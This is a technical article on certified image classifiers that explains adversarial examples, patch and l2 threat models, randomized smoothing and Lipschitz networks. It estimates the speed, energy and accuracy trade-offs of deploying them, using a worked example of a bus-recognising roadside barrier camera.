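# Speed, energy and accuracy of certified image classifiers in deployment

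## What a certified image classifier guarantees and what it costs

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "stop sign". A certified image classifier also provides a proof that no change to the image within a stated limit can alter the label. Researchers began building certified classifiers because changes too small for a person to notice can make ordinary ones return the wrong label. The proof requires computing time, and depending on the classifier, each image can need anywhere from one run of the network to a hundred thousand.

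### How a small change flips an answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it in a way people can hardly perceive. They searched for the change by adjusting the pixels in whatever direction raised the network's prediction error. The same change often worked on a different network trained on different images. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

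*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the outsized effect of such small changes to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of the roughly 150,000 colour values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker raises each value by one level out of 255 where its weight is positive and lowers it by one where its weight is negative. Each shift is invisible, but they all push the score the same way, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are equal in size, the attacker's pattern moves the score about 390 times as far as a typical random one, which is why adversarial images are easy to compute and rarely turn up by chance.

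Adversarial training, the obvious remedy, attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answer on the attacked images. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that searching for the worst change to an image gives only a lower bound on the true worst case. Even when an attack fails, a better search might find a change that fools the network.

Defences tested only against known attacks have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from a single conference and got around seven. Those seven hid the gradient, which most attacks follow to find a harmful change, but did not remove the harmful changes. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues later examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke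 all of them. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, but it offers no proof of robustness.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical guarantee. If f(x) is the label for image x, a certificate with certified radius r guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance r of x. Within that radius, the guarantee holds even against attacks not yet invented and attackers who know everything about the network. It is usually conservative, so the nearest image that changes the label may lie well beyond r.

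A classifier's resistance to attack is separate from the ability to prove that resistance. Brau and colleagues give the example of a network that aggressive training has made hard to fool but that offers no means of proof. With a simple linear classifier, anyone can calculate exactly how much an input must change before its label does, but that amount may be tiny.

A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a classifier that returns the same label with the same confidence for every image. All of its answers earn certificates, though most are wrong. They add that an image can earn a certificate even after an attacker has altered it, so a certificate cannot show whether someone has tampered with the image.

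Two accuracy figures therefore describe a certified classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. A classifier may also abstain, meaning it gives no answer or no certificate. An invented test set of ten images shows how the counting works at a radius of 0.5.

| Images | Answer | Certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
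|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | correct | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 | counts | counts |
| 5, 6 | correct | 0.1, 0.3 | counts | does not count |
| 7 | correct | abstains from certifying | counts | does not count |
| 8 | wrong | 0.8 | does not count | does not count |
| 9 | wrong | 0.2 | does not count | does not count |
| 10 | abstains from answering | none | does not count | does not count |

Clean accuracy here is 70% (7 of 10 images). Certified accuracy is 40% at a radius of 0.5, 50% at 0.25, where image 6 also qualifies, and 10% at 1.0. Because certified accuracy depends on the radius, a figure reported without one is meaningless.

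Five answers have certificates of at least 0.5, but the one for image 8 is wrong. In deployment, the operator does not have the true labels and so cannot tell that it is wrong.

A certification rate also depends on which images are counted. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that PatchGuard, an early defence, can certify 47.6% of the images it labels correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) puts PatchGuard's clean accuracy at 54.6%. If both figures describe the same model, its certified accuracy over all test images is only about 26%.

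A classifier that often abstains can look safe without being very useful. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each image and abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They also warn that an attacker can force abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie, using a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. The certificate still holds under such an attack, but the system gets no answer and needs another way to proceed.

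### Two threat models

A guarantee that holds "within a stated limit" requires a definition of the changes an attacker can make. Researchers call this definition the threat model, and two threat models matter here.

An ℓ2 perturbation can change every pixel. Its size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each colour value by less than one level.

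An adversarial patch is a small image region whose pixels the attacker can set to any values. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed one as a sticker. A standard network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the sticker on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The attacker does not need to know the scene in advance, and anyone can print a copy. The usual formal version, which Xiang and colleagues adopt, allows the attacker one patch anywhere in the image. Tests commonly use a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

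Certified accuracies under the ℓ2 and patch threat models measure different things, so they shouldn't be ranked against each other. A 2% patch on a 224 by 224 image covers about 1,000 pixels. Turning all of them from black to white is an ℓ2 change of about 55, while the largest radius at which Cohen and colleagues list an ImageNet result is 3. An ℓ2 certificate of that size therefore leaves nearly all patch attacks uncovered. Changing every colour value by one level is an ℓ2 change of only 1.5, but a patch certificate doesn't cover it because the change extends beyond any patch. Neither kind of certificate is likely to cover a rotated or shifted image, a gap that Cullen and colleagues raise.

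Even two ℓ2 results are comparable only at the same radius. Papers on single-pass networks usually report results at 36/255, or about 0.14, while papers on noisy voting often use 1.0. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) considered these radii so far apart that they trained a separate model for each. Their best ImageNet model at 36/255 reached a certified accuracy of 41.2%, and their best at 1.0 reached 22.4%.

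### Counting the cost

The basic unit of computation is the forward pass, one run of a network on one input. Counting passes is convenient because the count does not depend on the hardware, but one pass of a very large network can take more computation than several passes of a small one. The ImageNet models of Hu and colleagues have one and two billion parameters, while the earlier single-pass networks they compare them with have 51 to 86 million.

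Time and power limit a deployed system. Latency is the time from receiving one image to returning its answer, and throughput is the number of images processed per second. A system can have high throughput and still take long to answer for each image, because graphics processors work most efficiently on batches. If a processor handles 64 images together in 32 milliseconds, its throughput is 2,000 images per second, but no image gets an answer in less than 32 milliseconds, and an image that has to wait for the batch to fill takes longer. Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, measured throughput in batches on a data-centre processor, which is a suitable measure for sorting a photo archive. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the average end-to-end time per image, which is more useful for a single camera. Its experiments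 included two small computers, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4.

Energy per image is average power multiplied by processing time, divided by the number of images processed. A board that draws 15 watts and takes 20 milliseconds for one pass over an image uses 0.3 joules. If the classifier needs 100 passes per image, the board uses 30 joules.

Cullen and colleagues note that the many passes of a voting classifier are independent, so an operator can split them over any number of processors. This reduces latency, but energy use stays roughly the same because the total amount of work doesn't change.

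### One pass, many passes or several networks

What a certified classifier runs for each image largely determines its cost.

A single-pass model certifies an image by running one network about once. For ℓ2 perturbations, it computes the certificate from the gap between the two highest class scores and from a Lipschitz bound, which is an upper limit on how much the network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Some patch defences, such as PatchGuard, also need only one pass of the main network, because they limit how much of the image each internal feature depends on.

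Multi-pass voting runs one network on many altered copies of the image and combines the results. In randomized smoothing, the copies carry random noise, and the certificate holds with high statistical confidence. In patch defences, the copies have pieces cut away or masked so that at least some of them exclude the patch. Smoothing takes close to n times the computation of one forward pass, where n is the number of copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to label an ImageNet image with 100 copies and 110 seconds to certify one with about 100,000. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the usual ImageNet test would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, which agrees with the figure in *RRISE* (2026). Patch defences need less computation. Xiang and colleagues put many of them at 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended network.

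An ensemble runs several separately trained networks and combines their outputs. Smoothing an ensemble means running every network on every noisy copy, so with five networks and 100,000 noisy copies, one certificate takes 500,000 passes. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, say that the computation their ensemble needs grows linearly with the number of networks. That is correct, but their analysis treats the work each network does per image as a constant.

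Other methods start with an ordinary network and use a separate solver for the proof. Brau and colleagues consider this too slow for real-time use on networks of a useful size. For the common ReLU networks, an exact yes-or-no check is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method can explode as the network grows.

The literature uses "ensemble" loosely. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), it means many noisy passes of one network. That design is meant to avoid storing many models, since 100 copies of AlexNet, an early 240-megabyte image network, would fill 24 gigabytes. In *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023), it means the combined predictions on cut-down copies of one image. Horváth and colleagues, in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), use it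 for several separate networks, as do Sadig and colleagues. Some designs fall in between, such as the single network with several output heads in *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022).

From here on, "ensemble" means several separately trained networks, and "multi-pass voting" means taking a vote among one network's predictions on altered copies of an image. Multi-pass voting needs enough memory for only one network, however many copies are processed. An ensemble requires training every network, then either keeping them all in memory or loading them one after another.

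The extra passes improve accuracy. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy in 2019, using about 100,000 passes per certificate. Seven years later, the best single-pass model of Hu and colleagues reached 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 images, and each of their certificates has up to a 0.1% chance of error, whereas the single-pass certificate involves no sampling. Still, a gap of about 15 points is large, and so is the difference between one pass and 100,000. How much accuracy do extra passes add on a particular task, and when does a deployed system have the time and energy to run them?

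## Deciding what must be certified and how quickly

Before looking at any model, the operator has to decide what an attacker could change and by how much, whether each live image needs its own certificate, and how soon the answer must arrive. These decisions determine how many passes the system needs and how many it can run.

### What the attacker can change

The threat model depends on what the attacker can reach. An attacker who uploads the image file, or breaks into the link between camera and computer, can change every pixel slightly, and an ℓ2 radius describes that attack. If the attacker can reach only the scene, they can put up a sticker, which the patch threat model describes.

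An ℓ2 radius is easier to understand as a change in pixel values. A 224 by 224 colour image holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker changes d values by the same amount a, the ℓ2 size of the change is a√d, so a radius r allows a change of r/√d in each value. If r = 1 and the attacker changes every value, that is 1/388, or about two thirds of one step on the 0–255 scale. Image files usually store whole numbers, so an attacker who edits the file can't make two thirds of a step, but the same radius allows a full step in 65,025 of the values, or 43% of them.

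A perturbation of a given size can change each value more when it is confined to a small area. Within a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, a radius of 1 allows a change of 4.6 steps per value. A patch attacker can change each value in that square by up to 255 steps but cannot change the rest of the image.

The table applies the same conversion to other radii. The accuracies come from the ImageNet models of Cohen and colleagues, who picked the best noise level for each radius.

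| ℓ2 radius | Steps per value, whole image | Steps per value, 32 × 32 square | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 4.6 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 9.2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 12% | 44% |

Many attacks instead limit the largest change to any single value. Cullen and colleagues give the conversion between such measures, which for an ℓ2 certificate is again division by √d. A radius of 1 therefore covers every attack that changes no value by more than 0.66 steps. Covering changes of up to four steps per value would require a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

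A radius should also be reported with the image size, because certifying the same radius is a weaker result on a larger image. Spread evenly over a 56 by 56 image, a radius of 1 allows a change of 2.6 steps per value, four times as many as at 224 by 224. Cohen and colleagues add that larger images stay recognisable under heavier noise, which lets smoothing certify larger radii on them.

To certify against a patch, the operator has to convert its physical size into pixels. If the image shows a scene 2 metres wide, a 32-pixel square corresponds to a sticker 29 centimetres across. If the scene is 20 metres wide, the same square corresponds to a sticker almost 3 metres across. Xiang and colleagues' masking defence needs an estimate of the patch's size and shape in advance. Overestimating the size is safe but lowers certified accuracy.

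### Certifying live images or measuring beforehand

A system can compute a certificate for every image it receives. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes this as the standard use. An attacker may already have altered the image when the system certifies it. The system uses the classifier's prediction if the certificate holds at the required radius and abstains otherwise.

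A certificate for the received image guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every image within distance r of it. If the attacker moved the original image by at most r, this guarantee includes the original, which is the image the operator cares about, because distance is the same in both directions. The argument also works for patches, because if two images differ only inside one square, each is a patched version of the other.

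With a live certificate, the operator therefore knows that no attacker within the threat model changed this answer, but the answer may still be wrong. When Zargarbashi and colleagues ran smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, 70.1% of images received a certificate but only 56.1% received one for the correct label, so one certified answer in five was wrong.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. If they are right, live certificates are worth computing only where the system can do something else when one is missing, such as wait for the next image. They also advise showing certificates only to trusted users, since a certificate helps an attacker decide where to search.

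Abstaining has another drawback, which is that an attacker can trigger it. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 1.5 and the system requires 1.0. An attacker who moves the image by 1.0 may leave it with a radius of only 0.5, and the system then abstains. Only a starting radius of at least 2.0 rules this out. In the table above, 37% of images have a correct answer certified at 1.0, but only 19% have one certified at 2.0. A system that must certify each input it receives is therefore guaranteed to answer correctly on only 19% of images during such an attack, although its certified accuracy at 1.0 is 37%.

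The alternative is to measure certified accuracy on labelled images before the system goes live, which gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, certified accuracy is 61.6% for a 2% square patch, so no attacker with such a patch can push accuracy on those images below that figure. The operator learns how often the classifier withstands attack, but not which of its answers in deployment are safe.

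In this case the live system only has to make predictions, because the proof is about the prediction procedure itself. Suppose the proof shows that the procedure returns "bus" for every permitted alteration of a test image. The live system will then return "bus" for any of those altered images without repeating the proof. In the smoothing test of Zargarbashi and colleagues, choosing the label took 50 passes and certifying it took another 1,950. For a single-pass model, skipping live certification saves little computation, since the certificate comes with the prediction.

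Xiang and colleagues designed their certification procedure for measurement before deployment, and it takes the true label as an input. For a live image, the procedure can use the predicted label instead, because the proof works for any label.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a live check that needs less computation and gives a marginal guarantee. In their ImageNet test, they set the check so that, on average, it would approve an answer changed by an attacker for at most 5% of images. That may be enough for sorting photographs, but an operator who needs assurance about each certified image should ask for a pointwise guarantee.

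Certified accuracy measured beforehand applies only to the trained network and kind of image tested. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All ten had a clean accuracy of about 99.5%, but the share of images that a verifier could prove robust to changes of one particular size averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary less. Even so, an operator who retrains a published model should measure the new copy's certified accuracy.

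Le and Cao also checked whether the networks that did best on 50 test images did best on another 50. They did for the digits, but the link was weak for photographs of frost on Mars. Chance could explain the weak link, because with only 50 images it moves a score near 50% by about 7 points, and the Mars networks differed from each other by about that much. The test set therefore has to be large. For a certified accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points with 100 images and 3 points with 1,000.

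The test images should also come from the camera that the system will use. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested three traffic-sign systems on video from a moving vehicle. The systems' scores for finding and labelling signs were 20 to 30 percentage points lower than on still images. These systems were not certified, but certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so a similar drop would lower it too.

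### Turning a frame rate into passes

The number of passes available for each image is the time per image minus the time for other work, divided by the time per pass and rounded down. A camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves 33.3 milliseconds for each. If each pass takes 5 milliseconds, six fit in sequence, with 3.3 milliseconds to spare. If decoding and resizing the image take another 5 milliseconds, only five fit.

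The average pass time is too optimistic for this calculation. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for computers in cars that scores safety-critical tasks by the time within which 99.9% of queries finish. One object detector averaged 73 to 76 milliseconds per image on a shared server, but its 99.9% figure was 102 to 105 milliseconds, about 40% longer. If a 5-millisecond pass similarly stretches to 7 milliseconds, the number of passes that fit falls from six to four. Even the 99.9% standard allows one image in a thousand to run late, or one every 33 seconds at 30 images a second.

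The time available for each object shrinks further if a frame contains several. Mishra and colleagues' system runs on the small Jetson Orin Nano computer and takes about 20 milliseconds per sign. When it processed every frame, it ran at 13.25 frames a second, fewer than the camera supplied. They therefore ran the networks only on every k-th frame, tracked the signs in between and carried the labels forward. The system sustained 16.18 frames a second on a 55-minute drive.

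Skipping frames leaves time for more passes per image but adds delay. If a classifier processes every fifth frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera, it has 167 milliseconds per image, enough for 33 passes of 5 milliseconds. If an object appears just after a processed frame, the classifier doesn't start processing an image of it until almost 167 milliseconds later.

A voting classifier can run its passes side by side, so parallel hardware lets it complete more of them per frame. A processor that handles 64 copies together in 32 milliseconds fits 64 passes into one frame interval. Certifying every frame with 2,000 passes would still need about 30 such processors. If two processors take alternate frames, each image gets 67 milliseconds, enough for 13 sequential passes at 5 milliseconds each, but the answer arrives later.

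However, a deployed system may have no spare parallel capacity. In *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Analytics on Edge-Cloud Fabrics for City-Scale Camera Networks* (2026), Jetson computers batch frames from several cameras to keep their graphics processors busy. On such a machine, processing extra copies of one image displaces frames from other cameras.

The response deadline has to cover more than the network's running time. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) describes a roadside test site in Aveiro, Portugal, where the largest delay came from the camera's image acquisition. The video-handling software added another 0.08 seconds on average. If the stages overlap, such delays don't reduce the number of passes per frame, but they still postpone every answer.

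The energy available per image can be a tighter limit than the time. It equals the average power available divided by the number of images per second, so 10 watts at 10 images a second allows 1 joule per image. *Energy-Efficient Fast Object Detection on Edge Devices for IoT Systems* (2026) reports measurements on a Jetson that include 0.035 joules with MobileNet, a small network, and 0.39 joules in another configuration. One joule is enough for 28 runs at the lower figure and two at the higher.

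### A specification for a roadside camera

Suppose a camera controls a barrier that should open only for buses. A driver might stick a printed pattern on a car to pass it off as a bus. The camera and the classifier share a locked housing, so the operator decides that ℓ2 perturbations are not a concern. Each image is 224 pixels wide and shows an area 3 metres across, so a 32-pixel square corresponds to a sticker 43 centimetres wide.

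| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Threat | One square patch anywhere in the image |
| Size | Up to 32 × 32 pixels (43 cm); no ℓ2 radius required |
| Certification | Pointwise, on each live image labelled "bus" |
| Minimum clean accuracy | 90% |
| Minimum certified accuracy | 60% at this patch size, overall and among buses, on at least 1,000 labelled images of each kind from this camera |
| Worst-case latency | 100 ms from receiving the image to the answer, for 99.9% of images |
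| Energy | 1 joule per image, at 10 images a second |
| Action on abstention | Keep the barrier closed and try the next image; call an attendant after 3 seconds |

Live certificates suit this barrier because a short wait does little harm. If the classifier certifies "bus" for a car with a sticker, it would also have called the car a bus without the sticker. So no single sticker within the size limit can open the barrier for a vehicle that the classifier would otherwise reject, though a larger sticker or a second one might. Most real buses should get through within an image or two, but successive images of the same bus look alike, so a few buses may fail certification every time and need the attendant.

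If cropping and resizing take 10 milliseconds and a slow pass takes 7, the time limit allows 12 passes. On a board that draws 15 watts, 12 passes at a typical 5 milliseconds each use 0.9 joules, just within the energy limit.

The accuracy targets look attainable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one version of the defence by Xiang and colleagues reached 96.8% clean accuracy and 70.3% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. It processed 44 images a second on a workstation graphics card, but that figure covers prediction alone.

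If the images were sent over a public network, the operator might add an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 to the specification. Smoothing with 2,000 passes would take 10 seconds and 150 joules per image on this board. The operator would have to find a single-pass model that meets the accuracy targets, or pay for much more hardware and power.

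## Networks that certify in a single pass

At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, smoothing would take 2,000 passes, more than the operator of the bus barrier could run. A Lipschitz network, which is built to have a known Lipschitz bound, needs only one. Its certificate cannot be wrong, except through rounding in the arithmetic.

### From a score gap to a certified radius

A classifier computes one score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. It is 1-Lipschitz if changing the image by any ℓ2 distance changes the list of scores by at most that distance.

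To change the label, an attacker has to close the gap between the two highest scores. Suppose the gap is 0.30. The scores move least if the attacker splits the change evenly, lowering the top score by 0.15 and raising the runner-up by 0.15. The list of scores then moves by √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21. The scores can't move further than the image does, so the label is safe within a radius of 0.21 around the image.

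For a gap g, each score moves by g/2, and the distance is √(2 × (g/2)²) = g/√2. The certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is therefore

r = g/√2.

If the network has a Lipschitz bound L other than 1, Brau and colleagues give the radius as g/(L√2), where g is the gap between the two highest scores. The lower scores don't matter because they would need a larger change to the input to overtake the top score.

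A gap of 0.30 gives a radius of 0.21, or 54/255. Certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a gap of 0.20, and certifying a radius of 1.0 requires a gap of 1.41.

### Keeping the bound tight

Any network made of standard layers, apart from the attention layers in transformers, has a Lipschitz bound, but it is hard to find one low enough to be useful. The simplest method multiplies the bounds of the layers. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. For a linear layer, the bound is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector.

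The product is usually far too high because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction the most. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a bound of 2 and the product is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so their true bound is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is 4¹⁰, or about a million, while the true bound is still 1. A gap of 0.30 would then certify a radius of 0.0000002 instead of 0.21.

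Dividing each layer's weights by the layer's bound brings the product down to 1, but in the example each pair of layers then shrinks every change to a quarter of its size. After ten pairs, the scores hardly depend on the image and the gap is about a millionth of what it was, so the certificates are valid but useless.

Orthogonal layers avoid both problems. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. A stack of orthogonal layers therefore has a bound of exactly 1, which is also the product of the layer bounds.

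The functions between the linear layers must also be 1-Lipschitz. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, meets this condition but discards part of the signal. Prach and colleagues instead use MaxMin, which sorts the values in pairs without discarding any. Attention has no Lipschitz bound. Some researchers have designed substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

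Training also has to produce large gaps relative to the bound. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image closed it, so no method could have certified a larger radius. The Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24. A common training method penalises every image whose gap is smaller than √2 times the radius the designer wants. Training for a larger radius tends to lower clean accuracy.

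A mistake in the bound makes every certificate wrong. The power method, a popular way to estimate how much a matrix stretches vectors, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early gives a bound that is too low and certified radii that are too large. In the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"*, Prach and colleagues report that the published code for one method, ECO, did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in their network. They found this with a simple test that any buyer can repeat, which checks whether the spread of a batch of images around their average grows from one layer to the next. The spread cannot grow in a 1-Lipschitz network, so growth shows that the bound is wrong, but passing the test does not prove the bound right.

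### Training cost and running cost

To train most Lipschitz networks, the program learns unconstrained parameters and converts them into weights that cannot stretch a vector. It has to repeat the conversion after every update, which can make a layer slow to train. After training, the operator can convert the final parameters once and store the weights, so the same layer can still run fast.

In 2024 Prach and colleagues compared seven kinds of layer in the same convolutional architecture, training each network for 24 hours on one data-centre processor. A convolution applies the same small set of weights, its kernel, at every position in the image. The table covers their networks of about 25 million parameters on CIFAR-10, though the BCOP network has somewhat fewer.

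| Layer type | Rounds of the training images in 2 hours | Main work per layer in use | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 367 | 1 convolution | 73.4% | 61.0% |
| BCOP | 94 | 1 convolution | 74.0% | 60.5% |
| CPL | 522 | 2 convolutions | 76.6% | 65.1% |
| SLL | 353 | 2 convolutions | 75.3% | 62.8% |
| SOC | 201 | about 12 convolutions | 76.9% | 66.3% |
| Cayley | 70 | Fourier transforms | 74.4% | 61.0% |
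| LOT | 11 | Fourier transforms | 72.0% | 58.7% |

BCOP trains at less than a fifth of the speed of CPL, but in use it runs as fast as an ordinary convolution. SOC, by contrast, is slow in use because it approximates an orthogonal layer by a series of repeated convolutions on the image itself. There is no finished kernel to store, so SOC must compute the whole series for every image. Prach and colleagues used 5 terms of the series in training and 12 in use.

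They recommend AOL or BCOP where response time is critical, SOC where it is not, and CPL as the best compromise. On CIFAR-10, choosing AOL or BCOP over SOC lowers certified accuracy by about five points. On Imagenette, a set of 256 by 256 photographs in ten ImageNet classes, AOL reached 79.9% and BCOP 80.1% at the same radius, compared with 78.4% for SOC. CPL did best with 82.4%.

During training, the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. In use, most types need about as much memory as an ordinary network, because they no longer keep intermediate results. Cayley and LOT need more because they store a separate set of weights for each frequency. By the formulas in the appendix, a layer working on a 32 by 32 grid stores about 57 times as many numbers with Cayley as with an ordinary 3 by 3 kernel, and 114 times as many with LOT.

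More recent results suggest the layer type matters less when training data is plentiful. Hu and colleagues list seven types in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with extra images from an image generator. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, whereas the range in the 2024 comparison was almost eight points. An operator with enough data can therefore choose a layer type mainly by its speed and energy use.

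### BRONet and LipNeXt

Lai, Huang and colleagues introduced BRONet in 2025. It makes each weight matrix a reflection, which reverses a vector along some directions and leaves the others unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. Like Cayley, BRONet works with frequencies and has to run Fourier transforms on every image. Its training method puts less emphasis on images whose gap is already large, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest.

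LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, needs neither the conversion step nor convolutions. Its weight matrices start orthogonal, and each training update multiplies them by a small rotation, which keeps them orthogonal. The exact rotation takes a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues use an approximation that adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. They correct the accumulated error once per round of training.

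A network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. LipNeXt does this by shifting a quarter of its channels by one position, some up, some down, some left, some right. A shift moves numbers around without altering them, so it preserves length exactly. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves length only if it is a shift, with or without a change of sign. When they removed the shifts from a CIFAR-10 model, its certified accuracy fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

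All figures below come from Hu and colleagues, including those for BRONet.

| Test set and radius | Model | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
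| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. At about the same size as BRONet, it is only 0.6 points ahead in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt model more than twenty times as large. LipNeXt still leads by almost five points in clean accuracy. For a device with limited power, BRONet looks like the better starting point at this radius.

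Shrinking LipNeXt lowers its accuracy. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1.0, the version with 1 billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 30.0%, and a version one sixteenth its size reached 22.9%.

A radius of 36/255 is a much weaker guarantee on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet images are larger. Within that radius, an attacker could change 1,296 colour values by one step each, which is 42% of the values in a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of those in a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. The ImageNet result of 41.2% therefore applies to a very weak attacker.

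An operator can exploit this difference by shrinking the image first. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 32 by 32 one. The average of 49 changes is at most a seventh of their ℓ2 norm, so averaging shrinks any ℓ2 change by a factor of at least seven. If the program does not round the averages, a certified radius of 36/255 on the small image guarantees a radius of 252/255, or 0.99, on the original.

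This could solve the barrier operator's problem with a radius of 1.0. If recognising buses at 32 by 32 pixels is about as hard as CIFAR-10, the LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters would exceed the targets of 90% clean and 60% certified accuracy. However, the classifier would lose fine detail, and the certificate would still not cover stickers.

### What one pass costs

The largest LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters and uses each weight once at every position of its internal grid. If a 25-million-parameter network reuses its weights equally often, one pass of the largest LipNeXt takes about 80 times as much arithmetic, which is about what the smaller network needs for a vote over 80 noisy copies of an image.

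If the smaller network takes 5 milliseconds on the barrier's 15-watt board, LipNeXt would proportionally take 400 milliseconds and use 6 joules, exceeding the specification's limits of 100 milliseconds and 1 joule. The version with 64 million parameters would take about 13 milliseconds and use about 0.2 joules.

The difference may be smaller on large processors. Prach and colleagues found that doubling the width of an ordinary convolutional network quadrupled the arithmetic but at most doubled the training time, because parallel hardware handles wide layers more efficiently. If running time follows the same pattern, a network with 80 times the parameters would take about nine times as long to run. A small board has less idle capacity, so the slowdown there is likely to be closer to 80 times.

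Memory bandwidth also limits speed. At two bytes each, 2 billion weights fill 4 gigabytes. A board that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory needs 40 milliseconds to read them once, which is longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames of a typical camera. The same board can read 25 million weights of that size in half a millisecond.

Hu and colleagues report how fast their models train but not how long one takes to classify an image, though this can be roughly estimated from the training speed. The largest model needed 17.8 minutes for one round of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images on eight H100 data-centre processors, or 6.7 milliseconds of one processor's time per image. The forward pass usually takes about a third of a training step, so classifying an image in a large batch should take a little over 2 milliseconds. That would be fast enough for sorting a photo archive, but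 it is little guide to how long a single image would take on a small board.

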